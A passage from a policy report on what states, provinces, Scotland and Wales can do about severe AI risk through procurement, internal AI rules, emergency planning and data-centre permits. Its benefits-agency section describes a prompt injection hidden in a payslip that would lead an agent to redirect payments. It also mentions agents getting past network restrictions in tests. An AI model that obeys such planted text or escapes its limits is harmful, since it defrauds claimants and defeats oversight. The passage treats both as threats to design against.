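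A safety condition in a master agreement could reach thousands of buyers who had never thought about it. NASPO ValuePoint's *Cloud and Software Solutions* lists 58 suppliers on agreements that Utah negotiated, covering software that runs in the cloud or on a customer's own machines. Those agreements began on September 16, 2026 and run for ten years with no renewals, so the best time to negotiate a condition has passed. Utah could still propose an amendment. Any state could also put a condition in its own addendum or orders, but a condition in an addendum binds suppliers only for that state's purchases.

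Even a well-timed condition would need broad support. Each public body keeps its own purchasing authority, as NASPO ValuePoint explains, so a state that found the terms too strict could buy elsewhere. A lead state that wants many others to join therefore has good reason to avoid controversial terms.

Canada and the UK have similar arrangements. The Canadian federal government opens many of its supply agreements to provinces, cities, schools and hospitals through the Canadian Collaborative Procurement Initiative. Scotland Excel negotiates for all 32 Scottish councils, and a shared services organisation buys for the Welsh health service. Scottish and Welsh bodies can also order cloud services under G-Cloud, a UK-wide agreement written by officials in London. Scotland and Wales together have fewer than nine million people, so their best chance of influencing a developer through purchasing may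 be to persuade those officials to include a condition.

The GovAI Coalition doesn't buy anything, but its members share template policies, contract language and an AI FactSheet for suppliers. If hundreds of governments ask the same questions, a supplier has to prepare only one set of answers, and more sales depend on it. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to make such fact sheets mandatory when they award and renew contracts. The present sheet isn't designed to bring out evidence about severe risk, but the coalition could add a few questions on dangerous capabilities and incidents with little effort. The obvious step is to include the coalition's questions in NASPO ValuePoint's contracts.

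### What the Pentagon could and couldn't get from Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, a far larger buyer than any state, tried to make the frontier developer Anthropic change its terms. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

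Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to give up two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly for foreign saboteurs.

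The company sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the results conflict:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. The government plans to appeal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.
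- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that it would probably grant the request. According to a BBC report relayed by Jeong (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24, the Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, more than a month later than planned because so many of its systems relied on the model, and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead.

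The Pentagon won many concessions from Anthropic through ordinary bargaining. Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with fewer limits than the commercial one, and it dropped most of the remaining limits when asked. But it kept the last two limits despite the threat of losing the contract. The agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, about as much as all 621 state contracts combined.

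The wider measures threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told the California court that they would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. The company still refused, although it never had to bear the full loss because a preliminary injunction blocked the measures for more than five months. No state could make a comparable threat, because a state can decline to buy from a company but can't lawfully order every business that deals with the state to do the same. States may also not want to act on federal decisions. California has told its officials to check whether such federal labels are justified before state agencies act on them.

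However, a state that asked for better safety would face less resistance than the Pentagon did. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to abandon limits that it regarded as part of the reason the company exists, whereas a state requesting test results would be asking a developer to do a little more of what it says it already does. The dispute is better evidence about demands that are expensive to meet or conflict with a developer's principles, and about what happens when developers refuse them. The Pentagon ended up with other suppliers, and Anthropic kept its policy. Similarly, if a state set a demanding safety condition, it would likely buy from whichever developer accepted it, and the others would carry on as before.

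A buyer's own needs can also weaken its leverage, because a supplier will doubt a customer's threat to leave if the customer keeps asking for its latest product. Court papers cite April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, weeks after the president ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The agencies were free to use it because an injunction was in force.

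### What purchasing has done in other industries

Public buyers have changed companies' behaviour before, even in areas unrelated to the goods being bought. From 1965 a US executive order required federal contractors to take active steps to recruit and promote members of minority groups. Larger contractors had to write plans covering their whole workforce, and the Labor Department could inspect them and bar offenders from future contracts. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 and estimated the rule's effect from differences in when they became contractors. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing even after the company stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that this was partly because employers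 had learned better ways to assess applicants.

The effect was small but real, and it outlasted the contracts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use contracts to change a whole company. But it required the purchasing power of the entire federal government, a staff of inspectors, and conduct that inspectors could count. A province would have none of these when it asked a developer to restrain the developer's research agents.

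Even the federal government's purchasing has failed to redirect an industry when the rest of the market wanted something else. From 1990, the government required agencies buying computer networks to ask for products that followed OSI, an international set of standards. Manufacturers made these products, but most users, including many federal agencies, preferred the simpler protocols that now run the internet. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

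Local governments did better with green buildings in California. *Government green procurement spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard, with similar cities that had no such rule. Private builders adopted the standard faster in the cities with the rule, although it didn't apply to them. More local architects and other building professionals also became qualified in LEED. Cities had paid for the first projects, and private builders could then hire people who knew how to do the work.

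Public purchasing could also support the independent organisations that test AI models. There are few of them, and they rely on developers for much of their work and for the access they need. If public buyers across several states regularly required an outside assessment of any model they used, evaluators would have steady work that didn't depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. This might not change how developers train their models, but a national government that later required independent testing would have more people able to do it.

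## How can a government protect its own services and systems?

A government that can't regulate frontier developers, and buys too little from them to have much influence, can still set rules for its own staff without any developer's agreement. It can decide which AI systems its agencies use, which records those systems can access and what a person must check. These rules can limit the damage when a model fails or someone misuses it inside a public service, but they don't change how developers train models.

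A government has six main rules to choose from:

- An inventory lists the AI systems that public bodies use and who is responsible for each.
- An impact assessment makes officials write down, before they start, what could go wrong and how they would prevent it.
- Human review requires a person to approve a system's decisions, or at least to be able to reverse them.
- Access limits determine which records and systems an AI agent can read and which it can change.
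- Incident reporting requires an agency to tell a central office when something goes wrong.
- A product ban keeps a named tool off official devices and networks.

Access limits are probably the most effective protection against severe harm, because they prevent an agent from reaching systems it could damage. The general AI policies in these places contain much more about inventories and assessments than about access limits.

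### Ontario: an empty law and a working directive

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) lets the province require ministries, cities, universities, school boards and other public bodies to publish information about their AI systems, manage the risks, have a person oversee them and avoid prohibited uses. Each duty applies only to the bodies and circumstances that the cabinet names in a regulation. In March 2026 the province filed regulations on cyber security and children's data but none on AI, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). In *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*, Urosevic (2026) reports that a director at the province's privacy commissioner's office called the law "no more than an empty shell".

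No AI regulation appears to have followed. Even if one does, a breach won't invalidate an agency's decision, and the Act creates no duty of care that would let an injured person sue.

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which a cabinet committee put into effect in December 2024, sets binding rules for officials. Ministries must document the problem that AI is supposed to solve, decide whether its use is justified, rate the risk, apply suitable controls and keep monitoring. They must also report their uses every year, help publish a list of them, and disclose when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone. Provincial agencies have similar duties. The directive doesn't cover hospitals, universities or cities, although they may use its principles. In October 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators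 asked governments to make AI governance a legal requirement throughout health care (*Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds call for the*, 2026).

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is a rare check of how well this works in practice. It covers January to November 2025 and describes patchy compliance. For example, the directive requires testing on representative data, but the supplier of a new service that verifies people's identity from their faces reported that its test group of 214 people was "too small". The ministry had not dealt with the problem by the end of the audit.

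Everyday office use of AI was even less controlled. Over about four months, 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI websites, and about 60% of the sites scored five or lower out of ten for security. These scores deserve some caution because they come from Microsoft's software, and Microsoft also makes the province's only approved chatbot. That chatbot accounted for 6% of the use of popular generative AI sites. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had taken the province's optional course on responsible AI. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites and that about 23,000 people now use the approved tool each month, but the auditor has not verified this.

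Human review was also weaker than it looked. The province approved 20 products that write up doctors' conversations with patients. In tests before approval, 12 of them recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had.

In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients at an Ontario hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A former employee had used the tool, and apparently nobody had cut off its access when that person left. The incident was a privacy breach, but a more capable AI agent left with access to live systems could do much more harm.

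### Scotland and Wales: a ministerial order and voluntary guidance

Scottish ministers require public bodies to record their AI projects in a public register. The Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that the requirement would start with its own departments and then spread in phases. In March, Scotland's business minister confirmed in writing to a parliamentary committee that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector" (Lochhead, 2026). The requirement is government policy, not an Act of the Scottish Parliament, so a body that fails to record a project faces no obvious legal penalty.

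Compliance is hard to measure. In the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a response to a freedom of information request, officials wrote that they were still expanding the register's use and that no other central register existed, so they have no second list to show what is missing. A survey of 130 public-sector staff, reported in *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026), gives a rough idea of how staff use AI in practice. It found that AI tools are in everyday use, that staff rate their trust in them at 4.5 out of 10, and that the rules leave many grey areas.

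Scotland's commitment on ethical adoption consists mostly of plans. The government promised a framework by 2026, a library of tools that public bodies can adapt to their needs. Councils are to have full policies for developing AI by 2028, and *Embedding ethical and responsible AI part of new 'action plan'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported in October that councils had a new plan that includes responsible AI. Lochhead's letter puts a central team in charge of rolling out automated and "agentic" services at scale. One of the team's tools, ScotRedact, finds personal information in documents and leaves a person to decide what to remove. That is a sound division of labour, but agents that act by themselves will need firmer limits, and the 2028 deadline for council policies is late for setting them.

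Wales relies on guidance. In late 2024 the Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together the Welsh Government, public employers and trade unions, published advice on AI in public-sector workplaces. It encourages employers to involve staff early, be open about what a system does and keep people responsible for important decisions. A Welsh health board that gave an AI agent access to patient records would have to obey UK data protection law, but it could legally ignore this advice. Employers don't have to report whether they follow it, so it is hard to tell how many do.

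### North Carolina: how a promise becomes binding

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026), a study of North Carolina, explains why governments so often begin with lists. The title refers to two Sanskrit words that the economist Amartya Sen used to separate formal rules from what those rules deliver to people. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released an AI plan in July 2026. They also read 49 governance documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and recorded whether each of North Carolina's main instruments was in force and who could enforce it.

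By September 2026 the state had binding rules that let officials keep track of its own AI systems. An internal policy required inventories and monitoring, and an order by the governor had set up an oversight team in each cabinet agency. The policy also requires agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but it creates no enforceable right, so someone who isn't notified can't use it to demand notice. The July plan's 25 recommendations are advisory, though each has an owner and a deadline. They include telling benefits claimants about AI by March 2027 and keeping final decisions with a person.

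Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this order of events largely to authority and capacity. A governor can order an inventory without legislation, and an existing office can compile it, but a right to challenge a decision needs legislation, new staff and money. As one council member put it, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Two bills with enforcement provisions, including one that would require developers to report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, have not advanced since 2025.

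Legislators could see a published list and a plan and wrongly conclude that the state has dealt with the problem. The researchers call this "legitimacy before protection" but say they have not shown it happening. Their evidence from other states is also thin, since they rely on a single report for each of the other 18. Claimants in North Carolina can already appeal benefits decisions under general law, though someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to question its role.

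The study concerns individual rights, not severe risk, and a right of appeal won't help much if an AI agent deletes a benefits database. But a government can apply the study's test to any safety promise by asking whether it is in force, who must carry it out, and which law, budget line or contract backs it. An instruction to keep a manual backup for every automated service fails if there is no money to train staff for it.

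Few state officials seem to be asking about severe harm. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that the reports stressed benefits and discussed risks only briefly.

An inventory could still be useful in an emergency. If a developer withdrew a model or found that attackers could take control of it, officials would need to know within hours which services depend on it. The inventory would therefore have to record the model and version behind each product, and what each system can change. Canada's federal register of 409 systems gives an idea of what such lists tend to contain. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes fields for a system's purpose, users, data sources, supplier and use of personal information. It also finds that the register leaves out much of the human judgement and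 training needed to run the systems. None of the fields it describes would show an emergency manager whether an agent can send a payment.

### Bans on DeepSeek and similar tools

On January 31, 2025, Texas banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, along with several other Chinese-owned apps, from government devices. New York and Virginia announced similar bans within two weeks. Orders like these bind state agencies, and they are easier to enforce than most AI rules because officials can block a website across a whole network.

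Canadian governments acted at about the same time. An audit by the Auditor General of Ontario describes an AI website that raised privacy and security concerns in early 2025. The audit doesn't name the site, but the dates fit DeepSeek. The federal and British Columbia governments blocked the site in February. Ontario warned its staff that month but didn't block it until March, and staff could still use hundreds of other AI sites.

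These bans mainly keep official data away from a company that a foreign government may be able to compel. That is a good reason to adopt them, but they do almost nothing about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can still use the banned model. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a supplier can run one on American servers inside a product with a different name, and blocking DeepSeek's website won't prevent this.

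A list of permitted tools would work better than a list of forbidden ones, since officials wouldn't have to discover each new risky site before blocking it. Many private companies in Ontario's audit already restrict staff to approved generative AI. During the approval process, a government could also ask about the developer's safety framework, using the contract terms discussed earlier.

### An agent in a benefits agency

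Suppose a US state uses an AI agent to process unemployment claims. The agent reads applications, checks them against wage records, writes to claimants and prepares payments. The agency has 200,000 active claims and pays an average of $400 a week on each. The agent handles 2,000 claims a day.

A criminal could file a claim and attach a payslip with hidden instructions for the agent to replace the bank details on other people's claims with those of an account the criminal controls. This is a prompt injection, an attack that works because a model can treat material it was supposed to read as instructions to follow. If the agent can change every claim, one weekly payment run could send $80 million to the wrong account.

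The agency could have limited the agent's permissions like this:

| Task | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read records | Open only the claim it is working on, and only until it finishes |
| Ask for missing documents | Write to the claimant without approval |
| Pay a claim | Pay routine claims up to a fixed amount |
| Refuse a claim or allege fraud | Prepare a draft for a person to decide |
| Change bank details | Propose a change, which a person confirms with the claimant |
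| Change its own permissions or logs | Nothing |

With these limits, the hidden text fails because the agent can't open anyone else's claim. If that limit fails, the criminal still has to get past a person who phones the claimant. The agency could also add an automatic stop after 100 changes of bank details in a day. Then, even if every other safeguard failed, the day's changes would put about $40,000 of the next weekly payment run at risk instead of $80 million.

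The payment and records systems have to enforce these limits themselves. A written instruction not to open other files isn't enough, because the agent may misread it or work around it, or an attacker may override it. Technical barriers can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during tests in 2026, so the agency should use more than one.

Plans for human review also need to be realistic about staff time. If staff spent five minutes checking each of the 2,000 daily claims, they would need about 167 hours a day, or 24 people working seven hours each. Few agencies would hire that many people to check an automated system. With fewer, reviewers would soon approve whatever appeared on the screen, a habit that Ontario's directive calls automation bias. If only the riskiest tenth of the claims went to a person, two or three reviewers could do the work properly. Refusals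 and fraud allegations belong in that tenth, as Michigan's false accusations showed.

When something goes wrong, the agency should be able to suspend the agent within minutes and keep paying people without it. The agency also needs a log that the agent can't edit, showing the model version, the documents the agent read and every action it tried, including those the system blocked. The blocked actions may be the most valuable part of the log, because they reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt.

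Outsiders could learn things from such a log that they can't easily learn elsewhere. Evaluators mostly test models in artificial settings, and developers often can't see what happened to a customer's claimants. A public agency sees both the agent's actions and their consequences in real work, but the agency needs somewhere to send this evidence. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, though its definition of these incidents would exclude most failures in a benefits agency. Ontario's Act allows the cabinet to require reports as part of managing AI risks, so the province could set up its own reporting system without passing another law.

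A loss of $80 million would be a scandal, but it is far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If many states used the same product, though, an attack that worked against thirteen agencies of this size could cost more than $1 billion in a week. A state that catches the problem first can warn the others, though it can't prevent them from making the same mistake.

### Hospitals, water and emergencies

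Subnational governments run or oversee many of the services that would have to withstand an AI-enabled attack, so they have direct duties to protect those services. Rules for a government's own AI don't stop criminals from using other AI systems to attack them.

Ontario tightened its rules in July 2026. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, a guide to the new regulations, explains that colleges, universities, school boards, children's aid societies and most hospitals must name a cyber security contact, assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. The province cites AI among its reasons for acting, but none of the three duties mentions it. These rules don't cover municipal water systems or public health laboratories, though others may. Because AI models are improving so fast, a hospital that does well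 in one assessment could also be badly exposed before the next one two years later.

In Scotland and Wales, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, health bodies and emergency services to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. They can include an AI-enabled attack among those emergencies.

US states have sometimes resisted cyber security work. Nearly all of them enforce federal drinking water standards, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told them to check cyber security when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

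Water systems also show why simple physical safeguards are valuable. In 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He reversed the change at once. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. A pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose protects the town whether a hacker, an employee or an AI agent changes the setting.

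Public health laboratories offer similar protection against biological attacks. A laboratory that identifies an unusual disease a week earlier gives hospitals time to isolate patients and order supplies, though it can't stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Testing capacity, trained staff and wastewater monitoring would also help in a natural outbreak, which makes them easier to justify to a finance minister than a measure that helps only in an AI disaster.

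California comes closest to planning specifically for AI. A 2024 law, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, requires the state's emergency office to analyse threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. This analysis is not an emergency plan. The US government's cyber security agency went further in June 2024 by running an exercise with AI companies on how to respond to an AI security incident. No comparable exercise by a US state, a Canadian province, Scotland or Wales is widely known, although governments keep many security exercises confidential.

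An exercise could be as simple as officials spending a day working out what they would do if attackers disabled a hospital's records and a water utility's controls at the same time, while the developer of the model used by the benefits office shut it down without warning. This could reveal that too many services rely on one model before officials learn it from experience, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

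## Can planning and environmental permits for data centres reduce AI risk?

A government that refuses a permit can stop a company from building a data centre. This is a more direct power over a frontier developer than a purchasing contract or an office rule, but it covers the building, not the models inside. Permits can therefore reduce severe risk only by limiting how much computing power developers have, and one state or province can't limit that by much while companies can build elsewhere.

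### What a permit decision may take into account

In the United States, a large data centre usually needs zoning approval from the local government and environmental permits from a state or county agency. An air permit covers its backup diesel generators and any gas turbines. Other permits may cover wastewater, stormwater, damage to wetlands and the water it draws for cooling. The agency has only the authority a statute gives it, so an official deciding on an air permit assesses the turbines' emissions and their effect on local air.

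Environmental permits don't cover what an AI model can do, even at the sites that matter most for frontier AI. xAI trains its Grok models at a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which it powered partly with gas turbines that had no air permit. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after months of argument about smog and formaldehyde, but Grok's capabilities were outside its remit.

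Suppose the department had barred xAI from training any large model there until an outside evaluator had tested it for dangerous biological abilities. xAI would almost certainly have won in court, because air pollution laws give officials no authority over AI models. The department also couldn't have enforced the condition, because inspectors who measure turbine exhaust can't tell what the servers are computing.

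A state legislature could write a new permit law that did cover AI models, at least until Congress preempted it. A case about nuclear power suggests that the law's survival might then depend on its purpose. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities objected that federal law left radiation safety to a federal agency. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the California law because the state's concern was economic. Plants might have to close when they ran out of room for waste, and customers would pay. A ban based on radiation safety would have failed. A data centre pause justified by concerns about electricity bills and water should likewise be fairly safe from a federal AI law, but that protection would be at risk if a sponsor said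 the real aim was to slow dangerous AI.

In Scotland and Wales, councils decide most planning applications. They must consider the development plan and any other "material considerations", which must concern land use. Noise, traffic, emissions, water supply and pressure on local infrastructure can count. The House of Lords held in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980) that a planning condition must serve a planning purpose and relate fairly and reasonably to the development. Government guidance in both nations adds that councils must be able to enforce the condition.

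Courts apply these limits even to offers that would do some good. A company proposing a wind turbine in Gloucestershire promised 4% of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council counted this in the project's favour when it granted permission. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court quashed the permission because the money was unrelated to the use of the land. A promise to test AI models for dangerous capabilities would probably fail for the same reason, even if the council welcomed it.

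Planners do consider some dangers inside a building. They keep explosives stores and chemical works away from houses because those dangers are local and distance protects residents. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous to a town wherever its servers are, so moving the data centre would not reduce that danger.

### When Scottish and Welsh ministers take over

Scottish ministers can "call in" any planning application, which means they decide it instead of the council. They generally do so only if the application raises issues of national importance. They can also take over an appeal from the official who would otherwise decide it. Welsh ministers have a similar power for applications of more than local importance, and their policy lists national security and novel planning issues among the possible reasons for using it.

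A call-in lets ministers decide a planning application in place of the council, but it doesn't widen what they may consider. Ministers who refused a data centre because of the models it might train would face the same legal challenge as a council. The environmental regulators, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency and Natural Resources Wales, are in a similar position when they license generators.

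Ministers can still discourage a whole industry on proper planning grounds. In January 2015 the Scottish Government announced a moratorium on fracking and told councils to refer any applications to ministers. In October 2017 it announced what it called an effective ban. Ineos, a chemical company with licences to explore for gas, went to court. The government's lawyers argued that no legal ban existed, only a policy that ministers would weigh against the merits of each application. The judge dismissed the case on that basis in June 2018, and nobody has fracked in Scotland since.

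Ministers could take the same approach to large data centres if they were worried about electricity, water or emissions. They'd have to change policy first, because Scotland's national planning framework supports "green" data centres.

### New York's Executive Order 62

New York has gone further than any other state in using permits against data centres. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for data centres that use or could use 50 megawatts or more, enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes. The pause covers only discretionary permits (those that require officials to exercise judgement), such as certain air, water and wetlands permits.

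New York's order pausing data centre permits sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until another department finishes a study of the industry's effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. News reports often describe a one-year pause, and Hochul has spoken of about a year.

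Many projects can still proceed, including those whose applications the department had already accepted as complete and those that need only local approval. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. A permit rule can therefore distinguish between broad uses of a building, but distinguishing between models would require a much finer distinction. A frontier developer might claim that training a model is research, though Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes that exemption as covering only "specified research".

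The stated reason for the order is concern that ordinary customers will pay for the power lines that data centres need. By May 2026, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts in requests that joined the queue in 2025.

The next day, President Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" and demanded that Hochul reverse it, but she refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). Davis Wright Tremaine lists several grounds on which a company could sue, including that the governor may lack the power to suspend permits by order, but no lawsuit seems to have stopped the pause.

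At least one developer appears to have decided to wait. *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) reports that a $142 million sale of land for a data centre in western New York would go ahead despite the order, with a closing deadline in March 2027. In the town of Lansing, the pause added to local resistance. It affected a data centre that TeraWulf planned on the site of an old power station (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). By October most of the town board was leaning towards its own ban (*Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point*, 2026), which could outlast the governor's pause.

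The state legislature wants stricter rules, and on June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). For one year, the bill would stop the environmental department from issuing new permits to data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

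The bill's moratorium, like the order's, doesn't stop existing data centres from operating. It lets officials renew and modify old permits, and it exempts projects already under construction. Other parts of the bill set energy efficiency goals for existing data centres, renewable energy standards for those of 5 megawatts or more, and separate electricity and water rates for large ones, but none of these measures caps computing power. An owner could still replace old chips with faster ones in the same building, so the state's total computing power could keep rising during the moratorium.

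### Maine, Oregon and the other states

In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, a temporary moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more that would have been the first statewide pause in the country. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The bill therefore failed because of one redevelopment site, not because of a disagreement over whether Maine should slow AI.

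The Rockefeller Institute counted 15 states with moratorium proposals by June 8, 2026, including Maine and eight states it had not covered before. It reports that Virginia's proposal would apply to data centres of 1 megawatt or more, South Carolina's to those of at least 5 megawatts, and those in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin to those of at least 100. Wisconsin's would also stop existing data centres from operating.

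Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has acted without a new law, first by stopping state agencies from making land available for data centres. The state admitted at the time that it had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium. In OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026), a planner in Morrow County, where Amazon has built heavily, didn't think any planned project there used state land.

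In October Kotek went further and told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving new air and water permits for data centres, including expansions, until July 2027, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). So a governor who can't ban data centres may still be able to delay permits they need. The delay is limited for the biggest polluters, because the federal Clean Air Act requires a decision on their construction permits within a year of a complete application.

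The small city of Umatilla, Oregon, responded by declaring a state of emergency over the tax revenue it expected to lose. The city has more than 20 data centre projects operating or in development, about a fifth of the state's total. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) describes the council's resolution as a clear threat to sue.

#### What the sponsors want

New York's sponsors do not list AI safety among their reasons. Assemblymember Anna Kelles argues that the data centres proposed in the state could use nearly twice as much electricity as all its households. Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also quotes her on utility bills, public health and the climate. Senate sponsor Kristen Gonzalez adds water, land use and grid reliability in a summary on the New York State Senate (2026) website. Oregon's reasons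 are similar.

The version of the bill published by the New York State Senate orders a report on data centres' use of electricity, water and land, and on their pollution, electronic waste and public subsidies. The list is open-ended, so officials could add a chapter on catastrophic risk, but that would be an unusual task for an environmental department.

The report could still help people who study AI risk, because it must give the location, size and peak electricity demand of data centres in the state. Epoch AI already combines permit records with satellite images to estimate the computing power of the largest sites. Better records would let outsiders notice sooner when a company is preparing for a much bigger training run.

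At the national level, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "blanket moratorium" on data centre permits, according to The Highland County Press. He wants to give democracy time to catch up with the technology, an argument more closely related to AI risk than the state sponsors' argument.

### How much training fits into 50 megawatts?

New York chose its threshold with the electricity grid in mind, but it happens to be close to the one state laws use to define frontier models.

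An H100, the Nvidia chip that developers used for many of the leading models of 2024 and 2025, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included. Fifty megawatts is 50,000 kilowatts, so a data centre of that size can run about 36,000 of them. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a good training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying these together gives:

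36,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

That is just above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems use more power per chip, about 2.1 kilowatts all included, but each chip is two and a half times as fast.

| Chip | Chips in 50 MW | Operations in 90 days at 50 MW | Days to reach 10^26 at 50 MW | Days to reach 10^26 at 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
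| H100 | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 82 | 205 |
| GB200 | 24,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 49 | 121 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Developers can do part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's rated speed, so the newer chips could finish even sooner.

A data centre just under New York's limit could therefore train a model that counts as frontier in less than two months. One just under the legislature's 20-megawatt limit could do so in about four. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, so in principle a single building too small to be covered by the pause could have trained any of those.

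Training the largest models quickly requires a large site. A training run of 10^27 operations, about the size David Sacks associates with leading models, would take 16 months at a 50-megawatt site with GB200 chips. Finishing in 90 days would require about 270 megawatts.

The developer wouldn't need all the chips in one place, though. In ordinary training, chips work on different pieces of data and constantly combine their results, which requires very fast connections. Over longer distances, the developer can have each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then average the results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed on small models that this method, called DiLoCo, cut communication about 500-fold without making the model noticeably worse. Google also reported that year that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, using its own fast network.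 Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because much of the work is running copies of the model on tasks, which can be done anywhere. The developer could split the 270 megawatts among six 45-megawatt buildings in six counties, each below New York's threshold.

### Could pauses slow frontier AI?

One argument for using permits is that data centres are large, slow to build and hard to hide. Even a government that hosts no developer, and so can't inspect a training run in San Francisco, can see a construction site and refuse it a permit. It can do this without trusting anyone's safety framework or finding an evaluator.

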